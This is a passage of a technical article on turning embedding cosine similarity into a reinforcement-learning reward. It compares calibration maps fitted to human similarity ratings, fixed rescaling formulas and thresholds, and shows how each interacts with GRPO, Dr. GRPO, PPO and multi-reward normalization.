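All six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations (ρ) between 0.813 and 0.864, but the same cosine corresponded to very different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had a mean human rating between 0.699 and 0.763 for three of the encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The mean was 0.633 for bge-base-en-v1.5 and only 0.189 to 0.209 for e5-base-v2 and gte-base.

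Thresholds are unreliable for the same reason. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. A raw cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 84.5% with gte-base.

To measure the mismatch, Tacheny uses the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the pairs into bins by their score and compares the mean score in each bin with the mean human rating:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |h_b − s_b|,

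where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, N the total number, h_b the mean rating in the bin and s_b the mean score. Tacheny uses ten bins of equal width. A reliability diagram plots the same information, with the mean score of each bin on one axis and the mean rating on the other. Points on the diagonal mean that scores and ratings agree, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. For raw cosines, all six encoders lay below the diagonal.

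Suppose 60 answers have a mean cosine of 0.75 and a mean rating of 0.35, while 40 others have a mean cosine of 0.85 and a mean rating of 0.75. Weighting each group's gap between mean cosine and mean rating by its share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28.

A low ECE does not make a score useful. If the average rating is 0.5, scoring every answer 0.5 gives an ECE of zero but does not separate good answers from bad ones. Tacheny therefore also reports ρ, which can rank encoders differently from ECE. On his raw scores, e5-base-v2 had the best ρ of the six encoders and the second-worst ECE, while all-mpnet-base-v2 had the worst ρ and the best ECE.

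### Three maps from cosine to rating

Calibration fits a function that predicts the mean human rating from the raw cosine. It leaves the encoder and its embeddings unchanged. Other remedies, such as whitening, which spreads the embeddings more evenly, require recomputing every stored embedding.

Tacheny fitted a separate map for each encoder on 5,749 other pairs from the benchmark, minimizing the squared difference between the mapped cosine and the rating. He used only maps that never decrease as the cosine rises. A flexible curve such as a high-degree polynomial might fit the ratings more closely, but it could give a better-matching pair a lower value than a worse one.

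**The sigmoid** is an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b))).

The slope a sets how much the map stretches the encoder's narrow range, and b shifts the curve left or right. The curve crosses 0.5 at s = −b/a.

Two invented points are enough to work one out. Suppose answers with a cosine of 0.80 have a mean rating of 0.2, and answers with a cosine of 0.90 have a mean rating of 0.7. Rearranging the formula gives

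as + b = ln(g / (1 − g)),

which is −1.386 at the first point and 0.847 at the second. The slope is the difference divided by 0.10, or about 22.3, and b is about −19.3. The curve then gives these values:

| Raw cosine | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped value | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An exact copy of the reference gets only about 0.96, because the sigmoid is still rising at a cosine of 1, the highest possible value. In Tacheny's test, no sigmoid value reached 0.9, although people gave many of the most similar pairs the top rating.

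**Beta calibration** has three parameters, and the curve can rise at different rates near its two ends. It first shifts the cosine to u = (s + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and then computes

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u)))),

with a and b above zero. As the cosine approaches 1, ln(1 − u) falls without limit and the mapped value approaches 1, so beta calibration doesn't have the sigmoid's ceiling. A program has to cap u just below 1, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and an answer that copies the reference would trigger it.

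**Isotonic regression** fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, without assuming a formula. Suppose four answers, in order of rising cosine, have ratings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The second and third ratings are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their mean and returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Answers on the same step get the same value, even if their raw cosines differ. The method needs more rated examples than the two formulas to place its steps well.

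On the test pairs, all three maps brought the ECE of every encoder down to between 0.013 and 0.039:

| Encoder | ρ | Share of pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | ECE, raw | ECE, calibrated (three maps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.861 | 26.1% | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.819 | 26.9% | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.813 | 17.5% | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 |
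| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.859 | 41.8% | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.864 | 82.6% | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 |

The choice of map made little difference, since each encoder's three calibrated errors were within 0.004 of each other. The sigmoid and beta calibration did not change ρ, and the ties from isotonic regression changed it by at most 0.0007.

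Calibration also made thresholds comparable. Tacheny measured the share of pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8 that had a human rating of at least 0.8. Across encoders, this share ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% with raw cosines and from 78.9% to 85.9% with calibrated scores.

Tacheny found that calibration reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. The gap can't reach zero, because any two encoders put between 8.0% and 14.8% of the possible comparisons in opposite orders, and an increasing map doesn't change either encoder's order.

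### Why a borrowed map may fail

Tacheny then applied the same maps, without refitting them, to two other collections of rated sentence pairs. In SICK-R, people rated 9,927 pairs from 1 to 5 for how related the two sentences were. The ratings in STR-2022 come from people repeatedly picking the most and least related of four pairs. Removing pairs that shared a sentence with the STS Benchmark left 5,231.

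| Encoder | SICK-R, raw ECE | SICK-R, calibrated | STR-2022, raw ECE | STR-2022, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.056 | 0.081–0.086 | 0.031 | 0.123–0.125 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.051 | 0.085–0.088 | 0.046 | 0.136–0.137 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.041 | 0.107–0.111 | 0.046 | 0.138–0.140 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.117 | 0.091–0.096 | 0.159 | 0.112–0.115 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.252 | 0.094–0.099 | 0.340 | 0.135–0.140 |
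| gte-base | 0.262 | 0.064–0.072 | 0.357 | 0.079–0.083 |

The borrowed map increased the error for the first three encoders, roughly tripling it for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on STR-2022. It still reduced the error for the other three, because their raw scores had been so far off.

The mapped values were too low for every encoder, so Tacheny looks for the cause in the data and thinks the most plausible one is how people rated the pairs. Two sentences can be related without meaning the same thing, so the same pair may get a higher score for relatedness than for similarity. But the sentences and the mix of pairs also changed, and his experiment cannot separate these causes. The encoders were still comparable with one another, with an average gap of at most 0.085 on both collections.

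A map fitted on the STS Benchmark is even less likely to suit a reward for free-text answers. Almost all the benchmark's texts are single sentences (only 15 of the 2,758 test texts were longer), whereas a policy may write several paragraphs. The benchmark also contains many pairs about unrelated subjects, but answers to a prompt usually address the same question as the reference. Most answers with a cosine of 0.85 may therefore be on the right subject but get the facts wrong, and the map would rate them too highly.

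Another problem is that people who rate sentence pairs judge how similar the texts are, not whether either is true. Tacheny notes that in systems that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, the calibrated score estimates a similarity rating, not the probability that the stored answer is correct. Similarly, if people find the wrong answer about bread dough similar to its reference, a map fitted to their ratings gives the policy a high reward for that answer.

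### Calibrating on one's own task

A first check, which needs no human graders, is to score each answer against its own reference and then against references for other prompts. The second set of scores gives the encoder's floor for this task, much like Ethayarajh's baseline of random pairs. If the two sets overlap heavily, the encoder's scores barely distinguish answers that address the question from those that don't, and there is little point in paying people to grade answers.

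**Collecting answers.** The graded answers should come from the policy itself, on prompts like those in the training set. Adding some from a weaker and a stronger model helps, because the policy's answers may get better or worse during training. The cosines must come from the same pipeline as the reward, with the same extraction, prefix and token limit.

Most cosines will probably fall in a narrow band, so a random sample may contain few answers near either end of the range. Picking a fixed number of answers from each part of the range solves this. It does not bias the map, because the map estimates the mean grade at each cosine, but picking answers by their grade would. The ECE calculation should weight each part of the range by its real share of the answers.

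Graders should judge the answers on the quality the policy is meant to learn, usually correctness and completeness, using a scale that can be converted to 0–1. They should see the question but not the cosine. Having two people grade each answer shows how much of the scatter comes from the graders.

Even when the map is fitted to grades for correctness, it can only return the average grade for answers with the same cosine. Suppose ten answers have a cosine of 0.90, and graders give seven of them a 1 and three a 0. A well-fitted map assigns 0.7 to all ten, including the three wrong ones.

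**Plotting reliability.** Plotting each bin's mean grade against its mean cosine should come before any fitting. Bins with equal numbers of answers work better here than bins of equal width. With e5-base-v2, 82.6% of Tacheny's pairs would fall into the top two of ten equal-width bins, which hides most of the detail. If the mean grade doesn't rise with the cosine, a fitted map will be nearly flat, and the encoder or the references need attention first.

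It helps to plot different subjects and answer lengths separately. If a cosine of 0.85 corresponds to a grade of 0.8 on cooking questions and 0.4 on medical ones, a map fitted to equal numbers of both returns about 0.6. The overall ECE may still be close to zero, because the two errors cancel inside the bin before the formula takes the absolute value.

The sigmoid is a sensible default for fitting a few hundred grades, since it has only two parameters. Beta calibration is better when the top of the scale matters, and isotonic regression suits a larger sample. The test answers should come from prompts that the fit did not use. Splitting by answer would put answers to the same prompt in both the fitting and test sets, and because those answers share a reference, the test error would look too low.

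Small samples also produce some error by chance. Suppose the grades within a bin have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the bin holds 50 independent answers. The mean grade then has a standard error of 0.3/√50, or about 0.04, and even a perfect map would show an ECE of roughly 0.03. That is as large as some of Tacheny's calibrated errors, so a difference of 0.01 between two maps can't be distinguished from chance at this sample size. Answers to the same prompt are not fully independent, which increases the uncertainty.

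Each new encoder needs a new calibration map, even if it is only a new version of the same encoder. BAAI released version 1.5 of its encoders partly to change the distribution of their similarity scores, so a map fitted on the earlier version would be wrong for the new one. Changing the pooling, the prefix, the source of the references, the language or the kind of question also requires at least a new reliability plot.

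Training can make the map out of date. If the policy later reaches a cosine of 0.90 with a new kind of answer, the map still converts it to 0.7, even if graders would give those answers 0.3. The direct way to check for this is to grade a small new sample of answers from later checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training).

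## Mapping the cosine to a reward between 0 and 1

Fitting a map to human ratings requires graded answers. Several published rewards instead use a fixed formula to convert the raw cosine c into a reward r in or near the range 0 to 1. The formula's effect depends on the rest of the training setup. Several of these formulas lead to exactly the same training when the cosine is the only reward and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

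To compare them, take one invented group of four answers to the same prompt, with raw cosines of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92.

### The formulas and what they assume

The plainest map squeezes the range from −1 to 1 into the range from 0 to 1:

r = (1 + c) / 2

*Calibration-Reasoning Framework for Descriptive Speech Quality Assessment* (2026) uses this formula in GRPO training for a model that describes flaws in speech recordings. The four answers get rewards of 0.93, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The formula makes sense if the encoder produces cosines down to −1. If the encoder's lowest scores are already high, the rewards fall in a narrow range near 1. The random string that got a cosine of 0.79 from GTE-large would get a reward of about 0.90.

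Clipping keeps positive cosines as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

r = max(0, c)

Clipping negative cosines to 0 assumes that it doesn't matter how far below zero they lie. According to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automated grading, embedding cosines lie between 0 and 1 in practice, so clipping would rarely change anything. That assumption is safe for encoders like E5 but less safe for one that gives "cat" and "clock" a cosine of 0.039, because some unrelated texts may well fall below zero. Wang, Shi and colleagues clip the BERTScore F1 of the film character's line in the same way.

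Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, clips the cosine and then raises it to a power:

r = max(0, c)^α, with α ≥ 1

One researcher trained small GPT-2 models to imitate the short outputs of a stronger model, using the clipped cosine raised to a power α as the reward. An α of 1 leaves the clipped cosine unchanged. With α = 4, cosines of 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 become rewards of 0.55, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.72. When α is above 1, a gain in cosine adds more to the reward near the top of the scale than lower down. With α = 4, going from 0.90 to 0.92 adds 0.060, while going from 0.40 to 0.42 adds only 0.006.

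Another approach is to subtract a baseline b and stretch what remains:

r = (c − b) / (1 − b)

Zhang and colleagues offer this rescaling for BERTScore to make the scores easier to read, and they estimate b from random pairs of sentences. With b = 0.80, the four answers get 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. For a training reward, the floor measured on one's own task is a better estimate of b. The formula assumes the same floor for all prompts. It also gives negative rewards for cosines below b, so a cosine of 0.75 becomes −0.25.

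A threshold removes the negative rewards:

r = 0 if c ≤ τ, and (c − τ) / (1 − τ) if c > τ

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* uses this formula to train a model on Tibetan. The threshold τ is the similarity that the policy reached after a short round of supervised training on 5,000 examples. The stated aim is to refine answers that are already adequate instead of amplifying noise among poor ones. With τ = 0.90, the example group gets rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.20.

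*Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* uses a harder version, which gives +1 if a weighted mix of cosine, entailment and matching entities is above the threshold and −1 otherwise. If the mixed scores equaled the four cosines, a threshold of 0.90 would give −1, −1, −1 and +1.

The last formula uses two cosines:

r = k × (cosine with the reference − cosine with a generic text)

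*Shaping Explanations* uses the average embedding of randomly chosen texts from the dataset as the "generic text", and sets k to 4. The paper introduces the subtraction because explanations tend to have high cosines with one another, and reports that the result was never negative in practice and covered the range from 0 to 1 well. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, uses the same formula with k = 2 and an average over 3,000 texts. He trained a model to summarize citizens' opinions faithfully even when one opinion contains an instruction meant to manipulate the summary.

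If all four answers in the example have a cosine of 0.70 with the generic text, a k of 4 gives them rewards of 0.64, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.88, the same as subtracting a constant would. But the cosine with the generic text usually varies from answer to answer. If it is 0.66, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.78, the rewards are 0.80, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56, and the answer closest to the reference gets the lowest reward. This reversal may be desirable, because an answer that resembles every text in the dataset may be vague, but it may also penalize a good answer for using the subject's standard phrasing.

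The scaled difference can exceed 1, and copying the reference does not earn the highest reward. If the reference has a cosine of 0.70 with the generic text, an exact copy gets 4 × (1 − 0.70) = 1.2. An answer with a cosine of 0.90 to the reference and 0.55 to the generic text gets 4 × (0.90 − 0.55) = 1.4. The other formulas only put the cosine on a different scale, whereas this one is a different measure, so it needs its own check against human judgement.

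### Linear maps cancel under GRPO

Every increasing linear map has the form r = kc + d, with k above zero. If the raw cosines in a group have mean m and standard deviation σ, the mapped rewards have mean km + d and standard deviation kσ. The advantage is therefore

(kc + d − km − d) / (kσ) = (c − m) / σ,

which is the advantage of the raw cosine. The constant d disappears in the subtraction and the factor k in the division. In the example group, m is 0.89 and σ is 0.0224.

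| Map | Rewards | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine, or clipped at zero | 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| (1 + c)/2 | 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Baseline of 0.80 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Difference × 4, generic cosine always 0.70 | 0.64, 0.72, 0.80, 0.88 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Fourth power | 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.72 | −1.31, −0.48, 0.42, 1.37 |
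| Zero up to 0.90, linear above | 0, 0, 0, 0.20 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| −1 up to 0.90, +1 above | −1, −1, −1, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

These figures use a σ computed by dividing the sum of squares by four. Dividing by three, the other common convention, gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 for the raw cosine, but k and d still cancel.

Raising the cosine to the fourth power changes little, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a range as narrow as 0.06. Even the tenth power gives −1.25, −0.53, 0.35 and 1.43. The sigmoid fitted to human ratings in the previous section gives −1.39, −0.40, 0.51 and 1.28. Calibrating the reward therefore does little to change GRPO's behavior on a group like this, although the calibrated values are easier to interpret and to combine with other rewards.

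The cancellation requires every answer in the group to pass through the same map, so it fails when the program gives a fixed reward of zero to answers it couldn't extract. Suppose the fourth answer in the example lacks its markers and gets zero. With raw cosines, the rewards are 0.86, 0.88, 0.90 and 0, and the advantages are 0.52, 0.58, 0.63 and −1.73. The policy learns to write the markers but learns almost nothing about which answer is better. With a baseline of 0.80, the rewards are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0, and the advantages are 0, 0.53, 1.07 and −1.60, so the three extracted answers are further apart.

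A baseline can also give an unreadable output a higher reward than a readable answer. An answer with a cosine of 0.75 gets −0.25, which is worse than an unreadable output gets if failed extractions receive zero. The program should either clip the mapped reward at zero or give failed extractions the lowest value the map can produce.

### Thresholds and groups without a signal

A threshold of 0.90 lowers the third answer's advantage from 0.45 to −0.58, the same as that of the worst answer in the group. Only the answer above the threshold has a positive advantage. This helps if differences below 0.90 mean little and a human would reject all three answers in that range. If the cosine still tracks quality below 0.90, the threshold discards useful information.

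The two kinds of threshold give different advantages once several answers pass. For cosines of 0.86, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.98, the hard threshold gives advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, while the linear version gives −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and 1.68. Under the linear version, the answer at 0.92 passes but gets a negative advantage because the answer at 0.98 raises the group's mean reward.

If no answer in a group exceeds the threshold, every reward is the same and the group teaches nothing. Suppose each answer has a probability p of exceeding it, independently of the others. A group of G answers is then entirely below the threshold with probability

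(1 − p)^G.

If each answer has probability p of scoring above the threshold, all eight answers in a group fall below it in one of 256 groups when p = 0.5, and in 66% of groups when p = 0.05. A threshold that looks moderate across the whole dataset can therefore leave most groups on the harder prompts with no training signal, so the share of answers above it should be checked for each prompt.

A hard threshold also silences groups in which every answer passes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the total probability for rewards of 0 or 1 as

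p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The same formula holds for rewards of −1 and +1, which are a linear map of 0 and 1. As the policy improves, a hard threshold starts to provide a signal and later stops, while the linear version keeps distinguishing between answers above the threshold.

Bay and Yearick used the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate how common silent groups are in practice. With eight answers per problem, 44% of the groups would be all correct or all incorrect. This figure depends on the spread of difficulty in that dataset and doesn't carry over to cosines, but a free-text dataset with a badly placed threshold could easily have the same problem.

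Larger groups increase the average size of the GRPO update but require more sampled answers per prompt. Bay and Yearick compare this average with what a very large group would give. If half the answers to a prompt pass, a group of 11 reaches 95% of that size. If only 5% pass, it takes a group of 69. At the common group size of eight, the harder prompt gets an update about half that size.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples replacements. This keeps the batch full of usable groups, but generating the discarded answers still uses compute, and the prompts on which the policy does worst contribute least to training. Lowering the threshold or using a map without a threshold avoids both problems.

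### Small differences and encoder noise

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the gaps between rewards. A later group with cosines of 0.9000, 0.9002, 0.9004 and 0.9006 therefore gets the same advantages as the example group, even though a reader would probably find its four answers equally good.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that in mathematics, where rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never solves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that dividing by a small σ can also make the gradients unstable. With a cosine reward, σ is small whenever the encoder maps the answers to similar embeddings, which may happen more often as the policy converges on one way of answering.

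Part of any small difference in cosine is likely to be noise, meaning changes in the embedding that have nothing to do with quality, such as those caused by a comma or a synonym. To see its effect, treat each cosine as the sum of a quality part with standard deviation q and an independent noise part with standard deviation n. The correlation between an answer's advantage and its quality is then

q / √(q² + n²).

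With n = 0.004, the correlation is 0.98 in a group with q = 0.022 and 0.60 in a group with q = 0.003. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so the less reliable group moves the policy about as much as the more reliable one.

You can easily estimate a particular encoder's noise by editing a few dozen answers in ways no grader would care about, such as swapping two items in an unordered list, and measuring how much their cosine with the reference changes. If it typically changes by 0.004, groups with a σ near that value contain little information about quality. The edits cover only some sources of noise, so the estimate is a lower bound.

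Linear rescaling cannot fix this, because it stretches quality and noise by the same factor. A threshold can remove only the noise below it. Li and colleagues complain that metrics such as BERTScore give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers. Instead of changing the map, they trained their own scorer to try to widen the gaps that correspond to quality, which no map of the cosine can do on its own. They first put the human ratings s used for training, which run from 1 to 5, on a scale from 0 to 1 with the linear formula (s − 1)/4.

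Another remedy is to change the division. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop it in their variant Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which also removes the division by answer length. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean. In the example group, the advantages are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, and in the nearly uniform group they are a hundred times smaller.

A milder version adds a constant ε to the denominator, giving (r − m)/(σ + ε). Most implementations already do this to avoid dividing by zero, but with a tiny ε, such as the 10⁻⁶ that Wang, Shi and colleagues use. With ε = 0.01, the best answer in the example group has an advantage of 0.93, and the best in the nearly uniform group has 0.03. The advantage now depends on the scale of the reward again, so ε has to be chosen to suit the map. The baseline map with b = 0.80 multiplies every gap by 5, so an ε of 0.05 after the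 map has the same effect as 0.01 on the raw cosine.

### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Once the division by σ is gone, multiplying the reward by k changes training. The policy is trying to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. With a reward of kr, this becomes

k × average reward − β × KL = k × (average reward − (β/k) × KL).

The factor k in front makes the whole objective larger, much like a higher learning rate, and doesn't change which policy is best. Inside the brackets, the KL coefficient β becomes β/k, so multiplying the reward by 10 lets the policy move as far from its starting model as dividing β by 10 would.

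The size of the effect follows from a standard result that Gudiño-Rosero derives while comparing training methods. The policy that maximizes this objective gives an answer y the probability

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where q(y) is its probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, Z cancels, and the preference for the better one grows by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. For the answers with cosines of 0.86 and 0.92, and β = 0.05, three linear maps give very different results:

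| Map | Gap in reward | Growth in preference for the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + c)/2 | 0.03 | 1.8 times |
| Raw cosine | 0.06 | 3.3 times |
| Baseline of 0.80 | 0.30 | 403 times |

These maps are interchangeable under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Without that division, switching from the first map to the last is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient β by 10. If the policy started out equally likely to write either answer, it would barely prefer the better one under the first map and almost never write the worse one under the last.

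The same applies to leave-one-out methods such as RLOO, which compare each reward with the mean of the others. In the example, the best answer's reward is 0.04 above the mean of the other three, compared with 0.03 above the mean of the whole group. Bay and Yearick show that, for a group of G answers, the leave-one-out advantage is always G/(G − 1) times the group-mean advantage, here 4/3. A change of learning rate can compensate for this factor.

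Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on, trains a second model to predict the reward and measures each answer against that prediction. Adding a constant to every reward has no lasting effect, because the second model learns to include it in its predictions. Multiplying every reward by a factor k again acts like a smaller β, but only if the software does not normalize the advantages. Liu, Chen and colleagues note that normalizing them over a whole batch is a common trick. With this normalization, k cancels if the program applies the KL penalty separately in the loss, but it still matters if the program first subtracts the penalty from the reward, because the normalization then scales both together.

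In Plashchinsky's PPO experiments, the KL penalty measures how far the policy moves between updates, and its coefficient starts at only 0.00005. A larger reward in this setup makes each update larger, and the penalty does not pull the policy back towards the starting model.

Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO with a raw cosine causes the opposite problem. In the example group, the largest advantage drops from 1.34 to 0.03, a factor of about 45, while the KL penalty stays the same size. Training may then look as if the reward contained no signal, when β is too large for the reward's scale. Either a smaller β or a wider map fixes this.

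GRPO itself can cause a similar shift. Its advantages are measured in standard deviations, so the drift penalty, weighted by β, is also weighed against standard deviations. If σ in a typical group falls from 0.02 to 0.002 during a run, the penalty becomes ten times weaker in terms of cosine, even though the formula and β have not changed. A tenth of the improvement in cosine is then enough to offset the same amount of drift.

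Without the division, a curved map also changes how much each prompt contributes to the update. The fourth power has a slope of about 2.9 at a cosine of 0.90 and 0.26 at 0.40, so the same gap in cosine between answers produces an update about eleven times as large on a prompt where the policy is already close to the reference. If the low cosines belong to hard prompts, the fourth power slows learning on the prompts where the policy has the most to learn.

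### Adding other rewards

Most of the rewards above are added to other rewards. *Shaping Explanations*, for example, adds the difference of cosines to three rewards that are each 0 or 1: for the right final answer, correct tags and a non-empty block of reasoning.

Suppose the answers in the example group are also scored with such a 0-or-1 format reward for including some reasoning, and only the answer with the highest cosine leaves it out. With raw cosines, the totals are 1.86, 1.88, 1.90 and 0.92, and GRPO gives advantages of 0.53, 0.58, 0.63 and −1.73. The cosine has almost no influence because the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.433 in this group, against 0.022 for the cosine, so its variance is about 375 times as large. *Decomposer* (2026) warns that when GRPO normalizes only the sum, high-variance components can dominate the advantage even if the others have substantial weights.

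When the cosine is added to other rewards, the choice of linear map matters under GRPO as well. Applying the map to the total reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but rescaling the cosine alone changes its share of the total.

| Treatment of the cosine | Advantages with the format reward added |
|---|---|
| (1 + c)/2 | 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, −1.73 |
| Raw | 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, −1.73 |
| Baseline of 0.80 | 0.28, 0.57, 0.85, −1.70 |
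| Each reward normalized separately | −0.76, 0.13, 1.02, −0.39 |

The map (1 + c)/2 makes the imbalance worse because it halves the cosine's spread. The speech-quality work adds the mapped cosine to a 0-or-1 reward for predicting the right quality score. If its cosines run from 0.6 to 1, the mapped values span only 0.2, so when two answers differ on the 0-or-1 reward, that reward will usually determine which gets the higher total. That may be acceptable where the score matters more than the description, but it is an unstated consequence of the formula.

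The imbalance fades if the policy learns the format. Once all answers in a group include some reasoning, the format reward adds the same constant to each, so it cancels and the cosine determines the advantages. A reward for correct final answers keeps varying on hard questions, so it dominates for longer. *Shaping Explanations* acknowledges that its unweighted sum lets components with different numerical ranges influence the total unevenly, and leaves better normalization to future work.

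Weights are the usual remedy, but their effect depends on the spread of each reward. The Tibetan study gives similarity a weight of 1.5 and a check for mixed languages a weight of 1.0, because it treats meaning as the main objective. In the example group with τ = 0.90, the weighted similarity has a standard deviation of 0.13. If one of the four answers mixes languages, the check has a standard deviation of 0.43 and outweighs similarity despite its lower weight. This is reasonable for a constraint that no answer should break.

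*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. It then normalizes the sums over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. In the table above (before the batch step), the third answer has the highest advantage because it has both a good cosine and the right format. The fourth still has a negative advantage, but its high cosine now offsets part of the penalty.

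They also give a simpler example of the information lost by summing rewards before normalizing them. Two answers can each satisfy none, one or both of two requirements. If one answer satisfies none, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it satisfies one requirement or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it twice as much advantage for satisfying both. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves more generally that, in groups of at least three, GRPO gives the same advantage to different reward combinations with the same weighted sum, while normalizing each reward separately can generally distinguish them.

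Liu, Dong and colleagues tested their method on calling software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method and averaged the results:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division by σ | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

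The 0% matters to anyone who drops the division to avoid magnifying noise. The unequal reward ranges alone can't explain the failure, because correctness also had six times the range of the format reward under ordinary GRPO. A plausible explanation is that ordinary GRPO stretches every group to the same scale, including groups where only the format varies. Without the division, those groups produce small updates compared with groups where correctness varies by several points.

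GDPO's gains were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model (40.87% accuracy, against 39.20% for GRPO), and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some mathematics benchmarks. None of the experiments used a cosine reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues did use an embedding-based reward, and they normalize each of their four rewards separately within each group, with weights of 1.0 for format and similarity and 0.8 for the other two.

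Separate normalization has a drawback for cosines that does not appear in the tool-calling results. If the cosines in the example were nearly uniform, from 0.9000 to 0.9006, the format reward would outweigh their differences when GRPO normalizes only the sum, as it should. With separate normalization, the advantages would still be −0.76, 0.13, 1.02 and −0.39. A cosine difference of 0.0006 would then rank the first answer, which has the right format, below the fourth, which doesn't. Either using a larger ε in the denominator when normalizing the cosine or setting the cosine's advantage to zero whenever its σ is below the measured noise prevents this.

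Separate normalization makes weights easier to interpret, since a reward with a weight of 0.5 then counts half as much per standard deviation as one with a weight of 1. It doesn't guarantee that training will improve the highest-weighted reward the most. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit, which was much easier to satisfy. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit. On a benchmark of competition problems, they saw a clear change only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

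With GDPO, giving the length reward only to correct answers raised accuracy on the competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer could likewise reward cosine similarity only when a program has confirmed the final answer. A well-worded explanation of a wrong answer would then earn nothing for its wording. However, as with a threshold, the cosine would provide no signal for a group in which every final answer is wrong.

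### When rescaling matters

The table treats changes to the cosine reward alone and assumes that every answer passes through the same map.

| Training setup | Adding a constant | Multiplying by k | Using a curve or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, cosine as the only reward | No effect | No effect | Matters if the group spans a bend; a group entirely below a threshold teaches nothing |
| Dr. GRPO or RLOO, cosine as the only reward | No effect | Like dividing β by k | Also changes how much each prompt counts |
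| PPO without advantage normalization | No lasting effect | Like dividing β by k | Also changes how much each prompt counts |
| GRPO, several rewards added before normalizing | No effect | Changes the cosine's influence relative to the other rewards | Changes its influence and the spacing of the answers |
| Each reward normalized separately | No effect | No effect; the weights set the balance | Same as for GRPO with the cosine alone |
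| Fixed reward for failed extractions | Changes how a failure compares with a poor answer | Can change how strongly quality counts next to failure | Can put a failure level with a poor answer |
| Large ε in the denominator | No effect | Changes how strongly ε damps narrow groups | Changes which groups count as narrow |

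## Testing the reward against human judgement

Rescaling cosine similarity with an increasing function cannot make a correct answer score higher than a wrong one whose embedding is closer to the reference. Anyone building the reward therefore needs to know how often it ranks answers as human graders do, and which errors it misses.

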